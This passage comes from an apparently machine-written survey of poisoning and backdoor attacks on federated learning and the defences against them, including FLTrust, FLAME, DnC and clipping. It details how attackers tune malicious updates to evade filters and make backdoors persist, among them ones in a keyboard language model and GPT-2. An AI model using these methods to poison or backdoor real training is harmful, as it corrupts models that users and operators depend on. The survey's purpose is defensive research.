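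The search for γ closes in on the largest allowed value from both sides. In the min-max example, an attacker might start with γ = 2, which puts the malicious update 2.24 from (1, 1) and exceeds the limit. The attacker then tries 1.5, which is allowed, then 1.75, which is slightly too large, then 1.625, and so on towards 1.73. Fang and colleagues' method, which halves the value until it first succeeds, would have stopped at 1.

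These limits can allow larger shifts than the formula in *A Little Is Enough*. If honest values vary independently and equally in every parameter of a large model, and p is the reversed standard deviation, both limits allow a γ of about 1, which shifts every parameter by about one standard deviation. For ten malicious clients among 50, the earlier formula allows a shift of 0.25 standard deviations.

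### Which direction works

The choice of the direction p mattered as much as the search, and no direction was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, the reversed standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, the reversed signs by 16.3 and the reversed average by 14.2. On MNIST with Krum, the reversed average raised accuracy by 4.7 points, while the reversed signs lowered it by 24.1.

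The worked example shows why. The honest gradients there differ only in their second parameter, so the reversed standard deviation points along (0, −1). Min-max then allows the update (1, −1), which matches one honest client's. The average becomes (1, −0.25), so the first parameter still takes its full step.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had the attacker choose a perturbation direction by testing candidates on a small simulated federation built from its own clients' data. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation was generally also the most damaging in the full-size test.

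### Measured damage

The next table gives attack impact on CIFAR-10 in percentage points, with IID data and 10 malicious clients out of 50. The model was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. The attacker could not see the honest updates. Only the attacks in the first two columns are designed for the server's aggregation rule.

| Rule (accuracy without attack) | Fang and colleagues | Rule-specific search | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-max | Min-sum |
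|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum (53.5%) | 19.8 | 43.1 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 |
| Multi-Krum (67.6%) | 11.2 | 35.3 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Bulyan (66.9%) | 11.8 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean (67.7%) | 12.9 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 |
| Median (65.5%) | 12.6 | 39.1 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 |

The rule-specific search reduced accuracy under Krum to the level of random guessing. But against Bulyan, min-max and min-sum both did more damage than the search designed for that rule, so the rule-specific search did not find the worst case there. Small differences mean little because each figure is an average of three runs. Min-max did 3.9 points more damage to Multi-Krum without access to the honest updates than with it, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to chance.

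The comparison also puts Fang and colleagues' attack at a disadvantage. They had tested it mostly on non-IID data and measured the final model, whereas these tests used IID data and measured the best model from any round. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr acknowledge that the attack is effective on the artificial non-IID data in the original paper.

Knowing the honest updates helped the attacker most against Krum. On FEMNIST, a set of characters handwritten by 3,400 people, the rule-specific attack lowered Krum's accuracy by 30.0 points when the attacker saw the honest updates and by 2.9 when it had to estimate them. When the server drew only ten of the 50 CIFAR-10 clients in each round, the rule-specific attack on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by 9.8 points instead of 45.0.

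Min-max and min-sum have become standard tests. Zhang and colleagues include both in their benchmark, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) still uses them as representative attacks. But *FedReview* (2024) reports that both were ineffective in practical federated training, even when the server had no defence.

Its explanation starts from the direction. If p is the reversed honest average, scaled to length 1, the malicious update is simply the honest average multiplied by

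−(γ / length of the honest average − 1)

In the worked example this factor is −0.73. An attacker controlling one client in four would need a factor below −3 to reverse a plain average, so the attack can only slow training. *FedReview* notes that earlier tests mostly used single gradients or updates from a few local steps. Fang and colleagues had similarly found that their own attack did less damage when clients took more local steps, because the honest models then differed less and left the attacker less room.

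### Checking updates against trusted data

Fang and colleagues also proposed a defence. The server keeps a small labelled dataset, 100 images in their test. For each client, it computes the shared model with and without that client's update, then discards the f updates that most increase the loss on this dataset. With logistic regression on MNIST, the defence lowered the trimmed mean's error rate from 23% to 12%, its level without an attack. Krum's error rate fell only from 72% to 58%.

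Shejwalkar and Houmansadr object that malicious clients can protect each other by all sending enormous updates. Removing any one of these updates leaves the others in place, so no single update appears to do much harm. In their tests, this attack reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. But they seem to assume that the server averages the remaining updates, whereas Fang and colleagues pass them through a robust rule, which should still be able to cope with very large values.

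Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use the trusted data differently. In each round the server trains on its own data, called the root dataset, and obtains an update g₀. It then handles each client's update in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the client's update and g₀, and uses this as a trust score. Negative scores become 0.
2. It rescales the client's update to the length of g₀.
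3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose g₀ is (1, 0) in the worked example. The honest update (1, 0) gets a score of 1. The other two honest updates get 0.71 and shrink to (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The min-max update (−0.73, 0) points the opposite way from g₀, so its score is 0 and it has no effect. The server's result is (0.83, 0).

An attacker who knows this rule has to send an update that points partly in the direction of g₀. The update (0.6, 0.8), for example, gets a score of 0.6, and the result becomes (0.78, 0.16). This update pushes the model sideways but also contributes some forward movement. A longer vector would not help because the server rescales it.

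FLTrust does not need f as an input, and its theorem covers any number of malicious clients. The theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. Its bound on the final error also grows with √(d / size of the root dataset), which is 100 for a million parameters and 100 examples. The theorem therefore guarantees little for large networks, where the evidence for FLTrust is experimental.

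Cao and colleagues used a root dataset of 100 examples and made 20% of clients malicious. They gave the attacker full knowledge. These are the error rates for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Designed for Krum | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Designed for trimmed mean | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
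| Adapted to FLTrust | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |

On non-IID MNIST, a model trained only on the server's root dataset had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust, so the server still needs the clients' updates. Setting negative scores to 0 was also essential. Without that step, the error rate was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack tested.

The adaptive attack in the last row uses Fang and colleagues' objective with FLTrust as the aggregation rule. The attacker knows g₀ and every honest update, starts from the attack on the trimmed mean, and improves it through small random changes. Across six datasets, the error rate was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. This one search method found no serious weakness, and Cao and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist. They did not test min-max or min-sum,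 which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr presented at the same conference in February 2021.

FLTrust depends heavily on its root data. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 root examples came from a single class, instead of the usual 10%, the adaptive attack raised the error rate to 27%. With 60% from one class, the error rate reached 68%, and with 80% the model did no better than guessing even without an attack. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company could ask its employees to produce clean examples, for instance by typing on the keyboard. But employees may not write like the users, and the server would still need to see each client's update, which secure aggregation prevents.

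### Removing the main direction of variation

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), needs no trusted data. It assumes that malicious updates must pull the average in a shared direction to do harm, and that this pull should cause unusually large variation among the updates.

The server first picks a random sample of parameters, because using the whole model would take too much computation. It subtracts the average from each update and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the updates vary most. Each update's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction. The server removes the highest-scoring updates, choosing how many based on an assumed limit on f. It can repeat this with other random samples, and it averages the updates that were never removed.

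In the worked example, adding the min-max update (−0.73, 0) moves the average to (0.57, 0). The squared deviations add up to 2.25 in the first parameter and 2 in the second, so the server scores each update on the first. The malicious update scores 1.69 and each honest one 0.19, so the server removes the malicious update and the average returns to (1, 0).

With the min-sum update (0, 0), the deviations in the first parameter add up to only 0.75, so the server checks the second, where the honest clients disagree. On that parameter, (1, 1) and (1, −1) each score 1 and the malicious update scores 0, so the server removes an honest client. If it removes (1, 1), the result is (0.67, −0.33). The first parameter makes less progress than under plain averaging.

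DnC's theoretical guarantee applies only when the squared distance between the malicious and honest means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the malicious share and σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the updates in any direction. For a malicious share of 20%, the distance must be at least about 5.5σ.

Large models with IID data can meet this condition easily. An attack that shifts each of a million parameters by one standard deviation moves the update by 1,000σ if the parameters vary independently, and the shift is still about 100σ in a sample of 10,000 parameters. Honest updates lie just as far from their average, but in scattered directions, while the malicious updates all lie in the same direction.

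The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. To test DnC against an attacker who knew it, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr searched for the largest γ at which the server kept every malicious update. The attacker saw the honest updates and knew the algorithm, but not which parameters the server would sample. This was the most damaging attack on DnC, lowering AlexNet's accuracy from 67.6% to 61.5%. With Multi-Krum, the best of the earlier rules, the most damaging attack lowered accuracy to 30.8%. But the adaptive attack on DnC still used one of the three fixed directions, so an attacker who also searched for a direction in which honest clients disagree might do better.

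With non-IID data, an attacker can find such directions without any search. On FEMNIST, DnC reached 86.6% accuracy without an attack. When the attacker saw the honest updates, min-sum reduced accuracy to 7.3% and the adaptive attack reduced it to 8.0%. When the attacker had to estimate the honest updates from its own clients, no attack brought accuracy below 73.9%, which was better than any earlier rule in the same test. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried mixing clients' updates before filtering to make the updates more alike, but this made DnC much easier to attack when the attacker could not see the honest updates.

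## Backdoors under norm limits, and making them last (2019–2026)

Model replacement needs an update many times longer than any honest one, so a server can counter it with norm clipping, which shrinks every update longer than a bound M to length M and leaves shorter ones alone. The server doesn't need to compare clients or keep trusted data. In the one-weight example, the attacker sent an update of 30 to move the weight from 0.5 to 0.8. If the server clips updates to length 1, the weight moves by 0.01 instead of 0.30. The attacker would have to repeat the attack in 30 rounds to move it by 0.30, and honest clients could undo the progress in between.

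Sun and colleagues tested clipping on their handwritten-digit task, with 30 clients in each round. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had norms below 2, so a bound of 3 hardly affected them. They assumed that the attacker knows the bound and never exceeds it.

### Training inside the limit

An attacker who knows the bound could train a backdoored model without a limit and then shrink the update to fit, as in train-and-scale. With projected gradient descent, the attacker instead trains for a while, pulls the model back to the nearest point within the limit if it has moved too far from the shared model G, and repeats. This makes better use of the permitted length because applying the limit during training lets the attacker find the changes that help the backdoor most for their length.

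Suppose a model has two weights, and moving them by a and b gives a backdoor loss of

(a − 4)² + 9 × (b − 3)²

The loss starts at 97 and falls to zero at (4, 3), a distance of 5 from the start. If the limit is 1, shrinking the finished update gives (0.8, 0.6) and a loss of about 62. Projected gradient descent settles near (0.20, 0.98), where the loss is about 51. It mostly changes the second weight, because the backdoor depends more on that one.

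Sun and colleagues combined this with boosting. One malicious client among 30 with equal weight has a boost factor of 30, so it trains within M/30 of the shared model G and multiplies its update by 30. The boosted update has length at most M, so the server doesn't clip it. Averaging cancels the boost. For M = 3, the attacker must therefore fit a working backdoor into a model within 0.1 of G.

With one malicious client in every round, a norm bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise to each parameter helped, again with little loss of accuracy. The amount of noise is uncertain because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, while a figure gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is 0.16, about six times the value in the figure.

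The noise is a weak form of differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Sun and colleagues used far less noise than privacy would require and chose the amount by experiment. The noise probably hurts the backdoor more than the main task because only the attacker repairs the damage to the backdoor.

The attacker's share of the clients mattered as much as the bound. With 30 clients per round, one malicious client in every round corresponds to 3.3% of all clients, and one every ten rounds to 0.33%. Backdoors became much less effective as the share fell below 1%, even without clipping. In a population of ten million phones, which Sun and colleagues consider realistic, 3.3% would be 330,000 phones.

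They didn't claim to have tested the strongest possible attack, and noted that an attacker could search directly for the worst update within the bound or plan across several rounds. Honest clients also trained on correctly labelled examples, which worked against the backdoor.

### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) chose backdoors that honest clients have little reason to correct. These edge-case backdoors affect inputs that a good model would normally classify correctly but that rarely or never occur in the training and test data. Formally, each backdoor input has a probability of at most a small p under the data distribution. The definition excludes a probability of zero because a server can more easily recognise inputs from outside the distribution.

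For CIFAR-10, the backdoor made the model label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The dataset has plenty of aeroplanes but none in that airline's colours. For digits, the attacker labelled 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s. A third backdoor made a sentiment classifier treat positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative, and a fourth made a model complete sentences about Athens with unflattering words.

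Each of these inputs affects few users, so the backdoor can leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues worry about the people it affects, such as members of small ethnic groups or people with unusual handwriting.

They compared data poisoning with projected gradient descent, the latter both with and without boosting. In the main tests of defences, one malicious client took part every ten rounds. With ten clients a round, one update in 100 was malicious.

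| Defence | Data poisoning on CIFAR-10 | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | Backdoor succeeds | Backdoor succeeds |
| Krum | Fails | Backdoor succeeds |
| Multi-Krum | Fails | Backdoor succeeds |
| Geometric median | Backdoor succeeds | Backdoor succeeds |

The paper plots most of these results as curves, so they are hard to summarize as a single success rate. Projected gradient descent also worked against weak noise, though stronger noise suppressed the backdoor and somewhat reduced accuracy. As in earlier tests, the attacker did not need boosting against Krum.

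The digit experiment is the closest comparison with Sun and colleagues' work. It had the same number of clients, in total and in each round, and a tighter norm bound of 2. The attack still succeeded with a tenth as many malicious updates. But Wang and colleagues started from a model that already had 88% accuracy, and they targeted digits from church records that honest clients didn't have. The two results are compatible, because a bound that stops a backdoor on common inputs may be too loose to stop one on rare inputs.

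Wang and colleagues checked this explanation by giving honest clients some of the rare images with correct labels. The attack weakened on all five tasks as honest clients received more of these images, though it remained fairly strong when they held half. The researchers also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round to once in 100, and the share of malicious clients, from 0.5% to 5%. An attacker who took part less often needed longer to build up the backdoor, but could still do so if training ran long enough.

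Bagdasaryan and colleagues had suggested that backdoors use a network's spare capacity. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the width of an image network and the size of a sentiment model, and found that smaller versions were harder to backdoor but also worse at their main task.

### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Wang and colleagues also argue that a model vulnerable to adversarial examples is vulnerable to backdoors. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a slight change to an input produces a wrong answer, a small change to the weights can produce the same wrong answer on the unaltered input.

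Suppose a model with weights (2, 0.1) multiplies each input by its weights, adds the results, and answers "plane" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. A common image is (1, 0) and a rare one is (0, 1). Their totals are 2 and 0.1, so the model labels both "plane". Changing the rare image to (−0.1, 1) makes its total −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the model answers "truck". An attacker who can't alter the image can instead change the second weight from 0.1 to −0.1. The rare image's total is then also −0.1, so the model labels it "truck", while the common image's total is still 2.

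A small change is enough because the two images use different weights. If the rare image were (1, 0.1), almost the same as the common one, lowering its total by 0.2 without affecting the common image would require changing the second weight by 2, ten times as much.

For a layer of a neural network, the theorem bounds the required change by

ε × √(number of backdoor inputs) / ρ

Here ε is the size of the adversarial changes, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's responses to different inputs. It measures how distinct those responses are, and approaches zero when two inputs produce nearly the same response.

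The proof requires the layer's responses to all the inputs, ordinary and rare, to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are inputs. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is at least 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that one client can move the shared model to them. It makes backdoors on rare inputs plausible for large networks but doesn't prove that they are unavoidable in any particular federated system.

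Wang and colleagues also give two worst-case results on detection. They prove that checking whether a network agrees with a given correct function on every input is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. They also construct a pair of networks that differ only on an exponentially small share of inputs, where a gradient-based search is unlikely to find the difference. A trained network with an actual backdoor could be easier to examine.

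### The cost to honest clients

Krum blocked the data-poisoning version of the attack by rejecting unfamiliar updates, including honest ones. When Wang and colleagues gave correctly labelled Southwest images to ten honest clients, Krum never selected an update from any of them. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of these clients took part in the same round.

In another test, 90 clients held similar CIFAR-10 data, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from WOW, an Icelandic airline. Under Krum, the backdoor failed, but the server also rejected this client, and the model classified WOW planes badly. Without a defence, the model learned to recognise WOW planes but also acquired the backdoor.

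Noise had a similar effect. As the server added more, accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10's ordinary planes. The model learns rare inputs from only a few clients, whether they are honest or malicious, so a server that weakens the malicious contributions tends to weaken the honest ones too.

### Choosing the bound and the noise automatically

Sun and colleagues left open how to set the clipping bound and the noise. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, calculate both from the updates that arrive in each round, after first removing suspicious clients. The server goes through three stages:

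1. It compares the angles between the submitted models and looks for a single group containing more than half of them. It discards every model outside that group.
2. It finds the median length of all the updates and clips the remaining ones to that length.
3. It averages them and adds random noise in proportion to the clipping bound.

FLAME's first stage uses angles because boosting doesn't change them. Earlier methods divided clients into a fixed number of groups, so an attacker could hide one backdoor among the honest clients by planting several at once. FLAME doesn't require malicious models to form a group, because the server treats every model outside the majority as an outlier.

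Suppose five updates have lengths 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 30. The median is 1.2, so the server shortens the last two to 1.2 if they survived the first stage. As long as most clients are honest, the attacker can't push the median above the longest honest update. The bound also falls as honest updates shrink during training, whereas a fixed bound would allow malicious updates to be increasingly large relative to honest ones.

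The noise is meant to remove backdoors too subtle for the first two stages. Its standard deviation is

σ = (S/ε) × √(2 × ln(1.25/δ))

where S is the clipping bound and ε and δ are the usual measures of differential privacy, with smaller values giving stronger protection. The argument is that a differentially private training process gives almost the same model with or without the poisoned data. If clean training would produce the backdoor behaviour with probability 1%, then training with one poisoned contribution can raise this to at most e^ε × 1% + δ. For ε = 1, that is about 2.7%.

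In practice this guarantee is weak. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires noise of 4.8 times S in every parameter, although S is the maximum length of an entire update. In a model with a million parameters, the total noise would be about 4,800 times as long as the longest permitted update. A useful model needs far less noise and therefore a much larger ε, at which the inequality guarantees almost nothing. The protection also weakens when several malicious clients cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues prove their claim about which backdoors need the most noise only for linear models, and rely on experiments for neural networks.

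The FLAME paper reports that its defense removed backdoors with negligible loss of accuracy in image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection for internet-connected devices. The server has to compare individual models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents, so the paper also presents a cryptographic version that compares the models without revealing them.

### Parameters that honest clients rarely change

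Clipping makes a backdoor slower to plant, and honest training starts to remove it as soon as the attacker leaves. Edge-case backdoors resist removal because few honest clients have similar data. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) makes backdoors with common triggers last longer too, by choosing which parameters to change.

"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" (2022) relies on the observation that a small share of the parameters accounts for most of a typical gradient's norm. The attacker identifies the parameters that changed most in the shared model during the previous round and keeps its own update at zero for those. It trains the backdoor with the remaining parameters, which honest clients are less likely to overwrite.

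Suppose shifting weight A by 1 adds 1 to the backdoor's strength, while shifting weight B by 1 adds 0.8. Each round of honest training removes half of the remaining shift in A but only 5% of the remaining shift in B. An attacker who considers only the current round would choose A. After three rounds, the backdoor would have a strength of 0.125 in A and about 0.69 in B. Neurotoxin rules out A because honest clients change it most.

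Zhang and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker's last contribution during which the attack success rate stays above 50%. In every experiment, the server used norm clipping with the tightest bound that didn't slow ordinary training. These are the lifespans for next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with ten clients a round unless stated otherwise:

| Setting | Rounds attacked | Ordinary attack | Neurotoxin |
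|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 80 | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients a round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Shorter attack, no noise | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| Shorter attack, weak noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |

The gain was largest when the trigger was a single common word, after which the keyboard model would suggest an insulting sentence one word at a time. Honest clients use such a word constantly, so their updates soon overwrote the ordinary backdoor. Zhang and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, and on sentiment and image tasks. They found that it usually made backdoors last two to five times as long.

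Noise shortened the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor by about 40% and that of the ordinary attack's by about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates already change the parameters the ordinary backdoor relies on, so noise does relatively little extra damage. Neurotoxin uses parameters that honest updates change less, but noise affects those as much as any others.

A server could also apply only the largest changes in each round. Zhang and colleagues found that a defence of this kind weakened Neurotoxin, but the attack still outlasted the ordinary one. Neurotoxin targets parameters that usually change little, and one possible reason it survived is that the malicious update itself makes some of them change enough to be included.

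The Neurotoxin paper also measured how sensitive the backdoor is to small changes in the weights by looking at the curvature of its loss. The flatter the loss, the further later training can move the weights before the backdoor stops working. On CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin produced a flatter loss than the ordinary attack, which is consistent with its backdoor lasting longer.

During the attack, the attacker has one of the ten places in each round, apparently for 40 or 80 rounds in a row. If clients were selected at random from the 8,000, an attacker would need to control about 800 of them to expect that many places. Forty malicious updates are only about 0.2% of the 22,000 in the whole training run, but that percentage understates the attacker's share during the attack.

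### Planning for later rounds

In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who takes part only in occasional, randomly chosen rounds. Their attacker simulates what honest clients will do next and chooses the update that works best over several future rounds, whereas Neurotoxin uses a rule to avoid certain parameters.

Let G₁ be the shared model after the server has averaged the malicious update with honest ones, and G₂ to Gₖ the models after further rounds of honest training. The attacker chooses its update to minimise

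sum over the k models of (backdoor loss + main-task loss)

The attacker can't see the other clients' data, so it trains simulated honest clients on random samples of its own. It then works backwards through the simulated rounds to calculate how changes to its update would affect later models.

In the two-weight example, a backdoor in A has strengths of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three rounds, a total of 0.875. A backdoor in B has strengths of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.69, a total of about 2.17. The attacker therefore chooses B without needing a separate rule to exclude A. If A were far more effective than B, the attacker might still choose A, whereas Neurotoxin would exclude it regardless.

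Training ran for 2,000 rounds with ten clients in each. The attacker took part in 100 random rounds out of the first 500, or 50 for Reddit, and the server used norm clipping. The table gives the average attack success rate from the last attack to the end of training, over five runs:

| Task | Ordinary attack | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 59.4% | 80.6% |
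| Reddit, next word | 11.0% | 31.3% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 26.9% | 29.9% |

In one CIFAR-10 run, the backdoor still worked on 60% of test inputs at the end of training, about 1,500 rounds after the last attack, compared with 20% for the ordinary attack. Even without planning, these backdoors lasted much longer than those in the Neurotoxin experiments. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of trigger, since the CIFAR-10 backdoor used an artificial pattern that honest clients' images don't contain, whereas the Neurotoxin tests used common words. How long a backdoor lasts may depend more on its trigger than on how the attacker crafts the update.

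Wen and colleagues also compared their attack, which plans ahead, with Neurotoxin. Neurotoxin's backdoor lasted longer than the ordinary attack's but took longer to plant, and Neurotoxin did worse overall than their attack. They had to alter Neurotoxin for this test because an attacker who takes part only occasionally may not know the previous round's update. They instead estimated the most active parameters from the attacker's own data.

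Wen and colleagues' attack became less effective as client data grew more varied, although such variety usually helps an attacker hide. The attacker uses its own data to predict what other clients will do, and the prediction gets worse as their data differ. The attack still worked when the attacker had 100 images instead of the honest clients' 500, but it failed to model the other clients when random noise replaced the data used to simulate them. It also needed more malicious rounds when each round had more than 20 clients. Wen and colleagues tested at most 30 clients per round, far fewer than the 6,500 devices in a round of the Japanese keyboard run.

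Wen and colleagues designed this attack for norm clipping, and Krum, Multi-Krum and the median were effective against it, but all three noticeably lowered main-task accuracy. The trimmed mean lowered accuracy less but did not stop the attacker from planting the backdoor, which faded sooner than under clipping.

### Layers that carry the backdoor

An attacker facing Multi-Krum or FLAME has to keep the update's norm small and make the whole model resemble honest clients' models. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* that the attacker often needs to alter only a few of a network's layers.

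Researchers trained one copy of a model on clean data and another on backdoor data, then swapped layers between them. In a five-layer network, replacing one fully connected layer of the malicious model with its clean version removed the backdoor, and copying only the malicious version of that layer into the clean model created one. Larger networks also had a small set of such layers, mostly among the later ones, which combine simple features such as edges into objects.

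The attacker first averages clean models trained on its own clients' data to estimate a typical honest model. It then replaces only the critical layers with malicious ones. Before sending the result, it simulates the server's defence, and if the simulated server rejects the model, it restores some of those layers to their clean versions.

In the main experiments, 10% of 100 clients were malicious and the server drew ten clients a round. With non-IID CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, an image network, the results were:

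| Defence | Average success, ordinary backdoor | Average success, critical layers | Main-task accuracy, ordinary backdoor | Main-task accuracy, critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 70.5% | 89.1% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 4.0% | 90.1% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| FLAME | 7.2% | 90.2% | 76.0% | 71.5% |
| FLTrust | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% | 69.9% |

The attack defeated the two defences that had stopped the ordinary backdoor. Under FLAME, the server accepted 93% of the malicious models but only 59% of the honest ones. The malicious models started from an average, so they lay near the centre of the group, while honest clients with unusual data lay further out. Zhuang and colleagues say the attack doesn't reduce main-task accuracy, but with FLAME that accuracy was 4.5 points lower than under the ordinary backdoor, and with FLTrust it was 5.8 points lower.

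In a control experiment with FLAME and IID data, changing few layers was enough to get updates accepted, but the backdoor worked reliably only when those layers were the critical ones. When the attacker changed the same number of non-critical layers, the server accepted 98.5% of its models. But the attack success rate was 46.5% on ResNet-18, compared with 89.9% for the critical layers, and 3.4% on VGG19, another image network, compared with 83.9%.

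A second version of the attack targets a defence that reverses the learning rate for parameters on which clients disagree about the direction of change. The defence would turn a malicious change of +0.1 into −0.1, so the attacker sends −0.1 in the critical layers and the server turns it into +0.1. On a small network for clothing images, this raised the average success rate from 15% to 66%. This version failed on both larger networks, where the defence wasn't reversing the relevant parameters and had not stopped the ordinary backdoor either.

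Checking each layer separately should make it harder to hide a large change in one layer among honest values in the rest. Zhuang and colleagues tested their attack against adaptive defences of this kind and report a success rate of at least 52%. The attack could also plant a backdoor with only 2% of clients malicious. It can't use the large boost factors that model replacement needs to work in a single round, because a greatly enlarged layer would stand out under a strict distance check. The attacker therefore has to take part repeatedly. Malicious clients kept participating in these experiments, so the high success rates don't show how long the backdoor would last without them.

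## Provable limits on undetected damage (2020–2024)

Attackers have found ways past almost every defence described so far. Better filters could close only some of these gaps. When honest clients' data differ, a malicious client can send the same update that an honest client with unusual data would send, and no aggregation rule can treat the two differently.

### Two cases the server can't tell apart

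Suppose five clients each report a value for one parameter. Four report 1 and the fifth reports 6. The server knows that one client is malicious, but not which one.

In a simple example, a server receives the updates 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 from five clients, one of which is malicious, and has to estimate the average of the honest updates. If the fifth client is malicious, the honest average is 1. If one of the other four is malicious, the fifth is an honest client with unusual data, and the honest average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 6)/4 = 2.25. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. The two averages are 1.25 apart, so any answer is off by at least 0.625 in one of the cases.

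| Server's answer | Error if the fifth client is malicious | Error if one of the four is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (median, trimmed mean or Krum) | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1.625 (halfway) | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 (plain average) | 1 | 0.25 |

Records of earlier rounds help against a small bias that builds up over time, but they don't help distinguish an attacker from an honest hospital with unusual patients, because that hospital sends unusual updates in every round. Larger batches don't help either, since they reduce only random noise and the difference comes from the data.

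### How the unavoidable error grows

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) turned this argument into a lower bound on the error of any training algorithm in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. In their version, all five clients are honest in one of the two cases and the right answer is 2, so a server that answers 1 as a precaution against attack is wrong. In the other case, the malicious clients behave exactly as honest clients with different data would, so the attack in the proof needs no specially crafted update.

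Let G² be the mean squared distance of the honest clients' gradients from their average, or an upper limit on it if it changes during training. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for every algorithm there are clients for which the final model's squared gradient is at least

¼ × (f/n) × G²

This gradient would be zero at the best model for the honest clients. The bound holds no matter how long training runs, including for randomized algorithms. The proof uses simple, bowl-shaped loss functions, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complicated losses of neural networks.

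Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a slightly stronger version for exactly f malicious clients:

¼ × f/(n − 2f) × G²

The example of the five clients shows where this bound comes from. Suppose each client's gradient is x minus its reported value, so that the best x is the average of the honest clients' values. If the fifth client is honest, the honest values are 1, 1, 1 and 6, and their mean squared distance from their average is 4.69. With n = 5 and f = 1, the bound is ¼ × ⅓ × 4.69 = 0.39, which is the square of 0.625.

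For 100 clients, the bound on the gradient's length works out as follows:

| Malicious clients | Smallest guaranteed error, as a multiple of G |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.29 |
| 40 | 0.71 |
| 49 | 2.47 |

The error is proportional to G, which measures how much clients' data differ. It grows roughly with the square root of the malicious share f while f is small, and much faster as f approaches one half, where no guarantee is possible.

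These are worst cases. The theorems show that some sets of clients allow this much harm, not that every set does.

### When one model can fit every client

The bound depends on honest clients' gradients still differing when training ends. If the model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, their gradients all shrink to zero at the same parameter values. The differences between them shrink too, which makes it harder for a malicious client to disguise a harmful update. In the example, one number can't equal both 1 and 6, but a larger model could output 1 for one client and 6 for the other if their inputs differ.

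Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can reach an exact optimum in this situation. They require the mean squared distance between honest gradients and their average to be at most B² times the squared length of that average, where

B² < 1/(60 × c × f/n)

and c measures the quality of the aggregation rule. This is a demanding condition. By the paper's own formula, c is at least 16 for the geometric median combined with the bucketing step described below. With 10% of clients malicious, honest gradients could then typically differ from their average by only about a tenth of its length. The server can tolerate more disagreement if some of it is allowed to remain at the optimum, but then the permanent error returns.

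In their MNIST tests, larger networks did have a smaller B², and their training loss fell faster despite the attackers. That helps against untargeted attacks but may not help against backdoors, since Wang and colleagues found that larger networks were easier to backdoor.

### Copying an honest client

The two-case argument also suggests an attack. In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every malicious client sends an exact copy of the same honest client's update. No test that examines each update separately can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The copies do harm by giving that client's data too much influence.

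Suppose four honest clients send −1 and four send +1, so the honest average is 0. Two malicious clients copy one that sends +1, so the server receives six values of +1 and four of −1. The median and Krum both give +1, while the plain average gives only 0.2. With 98 honest clients, again evenly split, and two malicious clients sending +1, the median and Krum would still give +1, although the average would be just 0.02.

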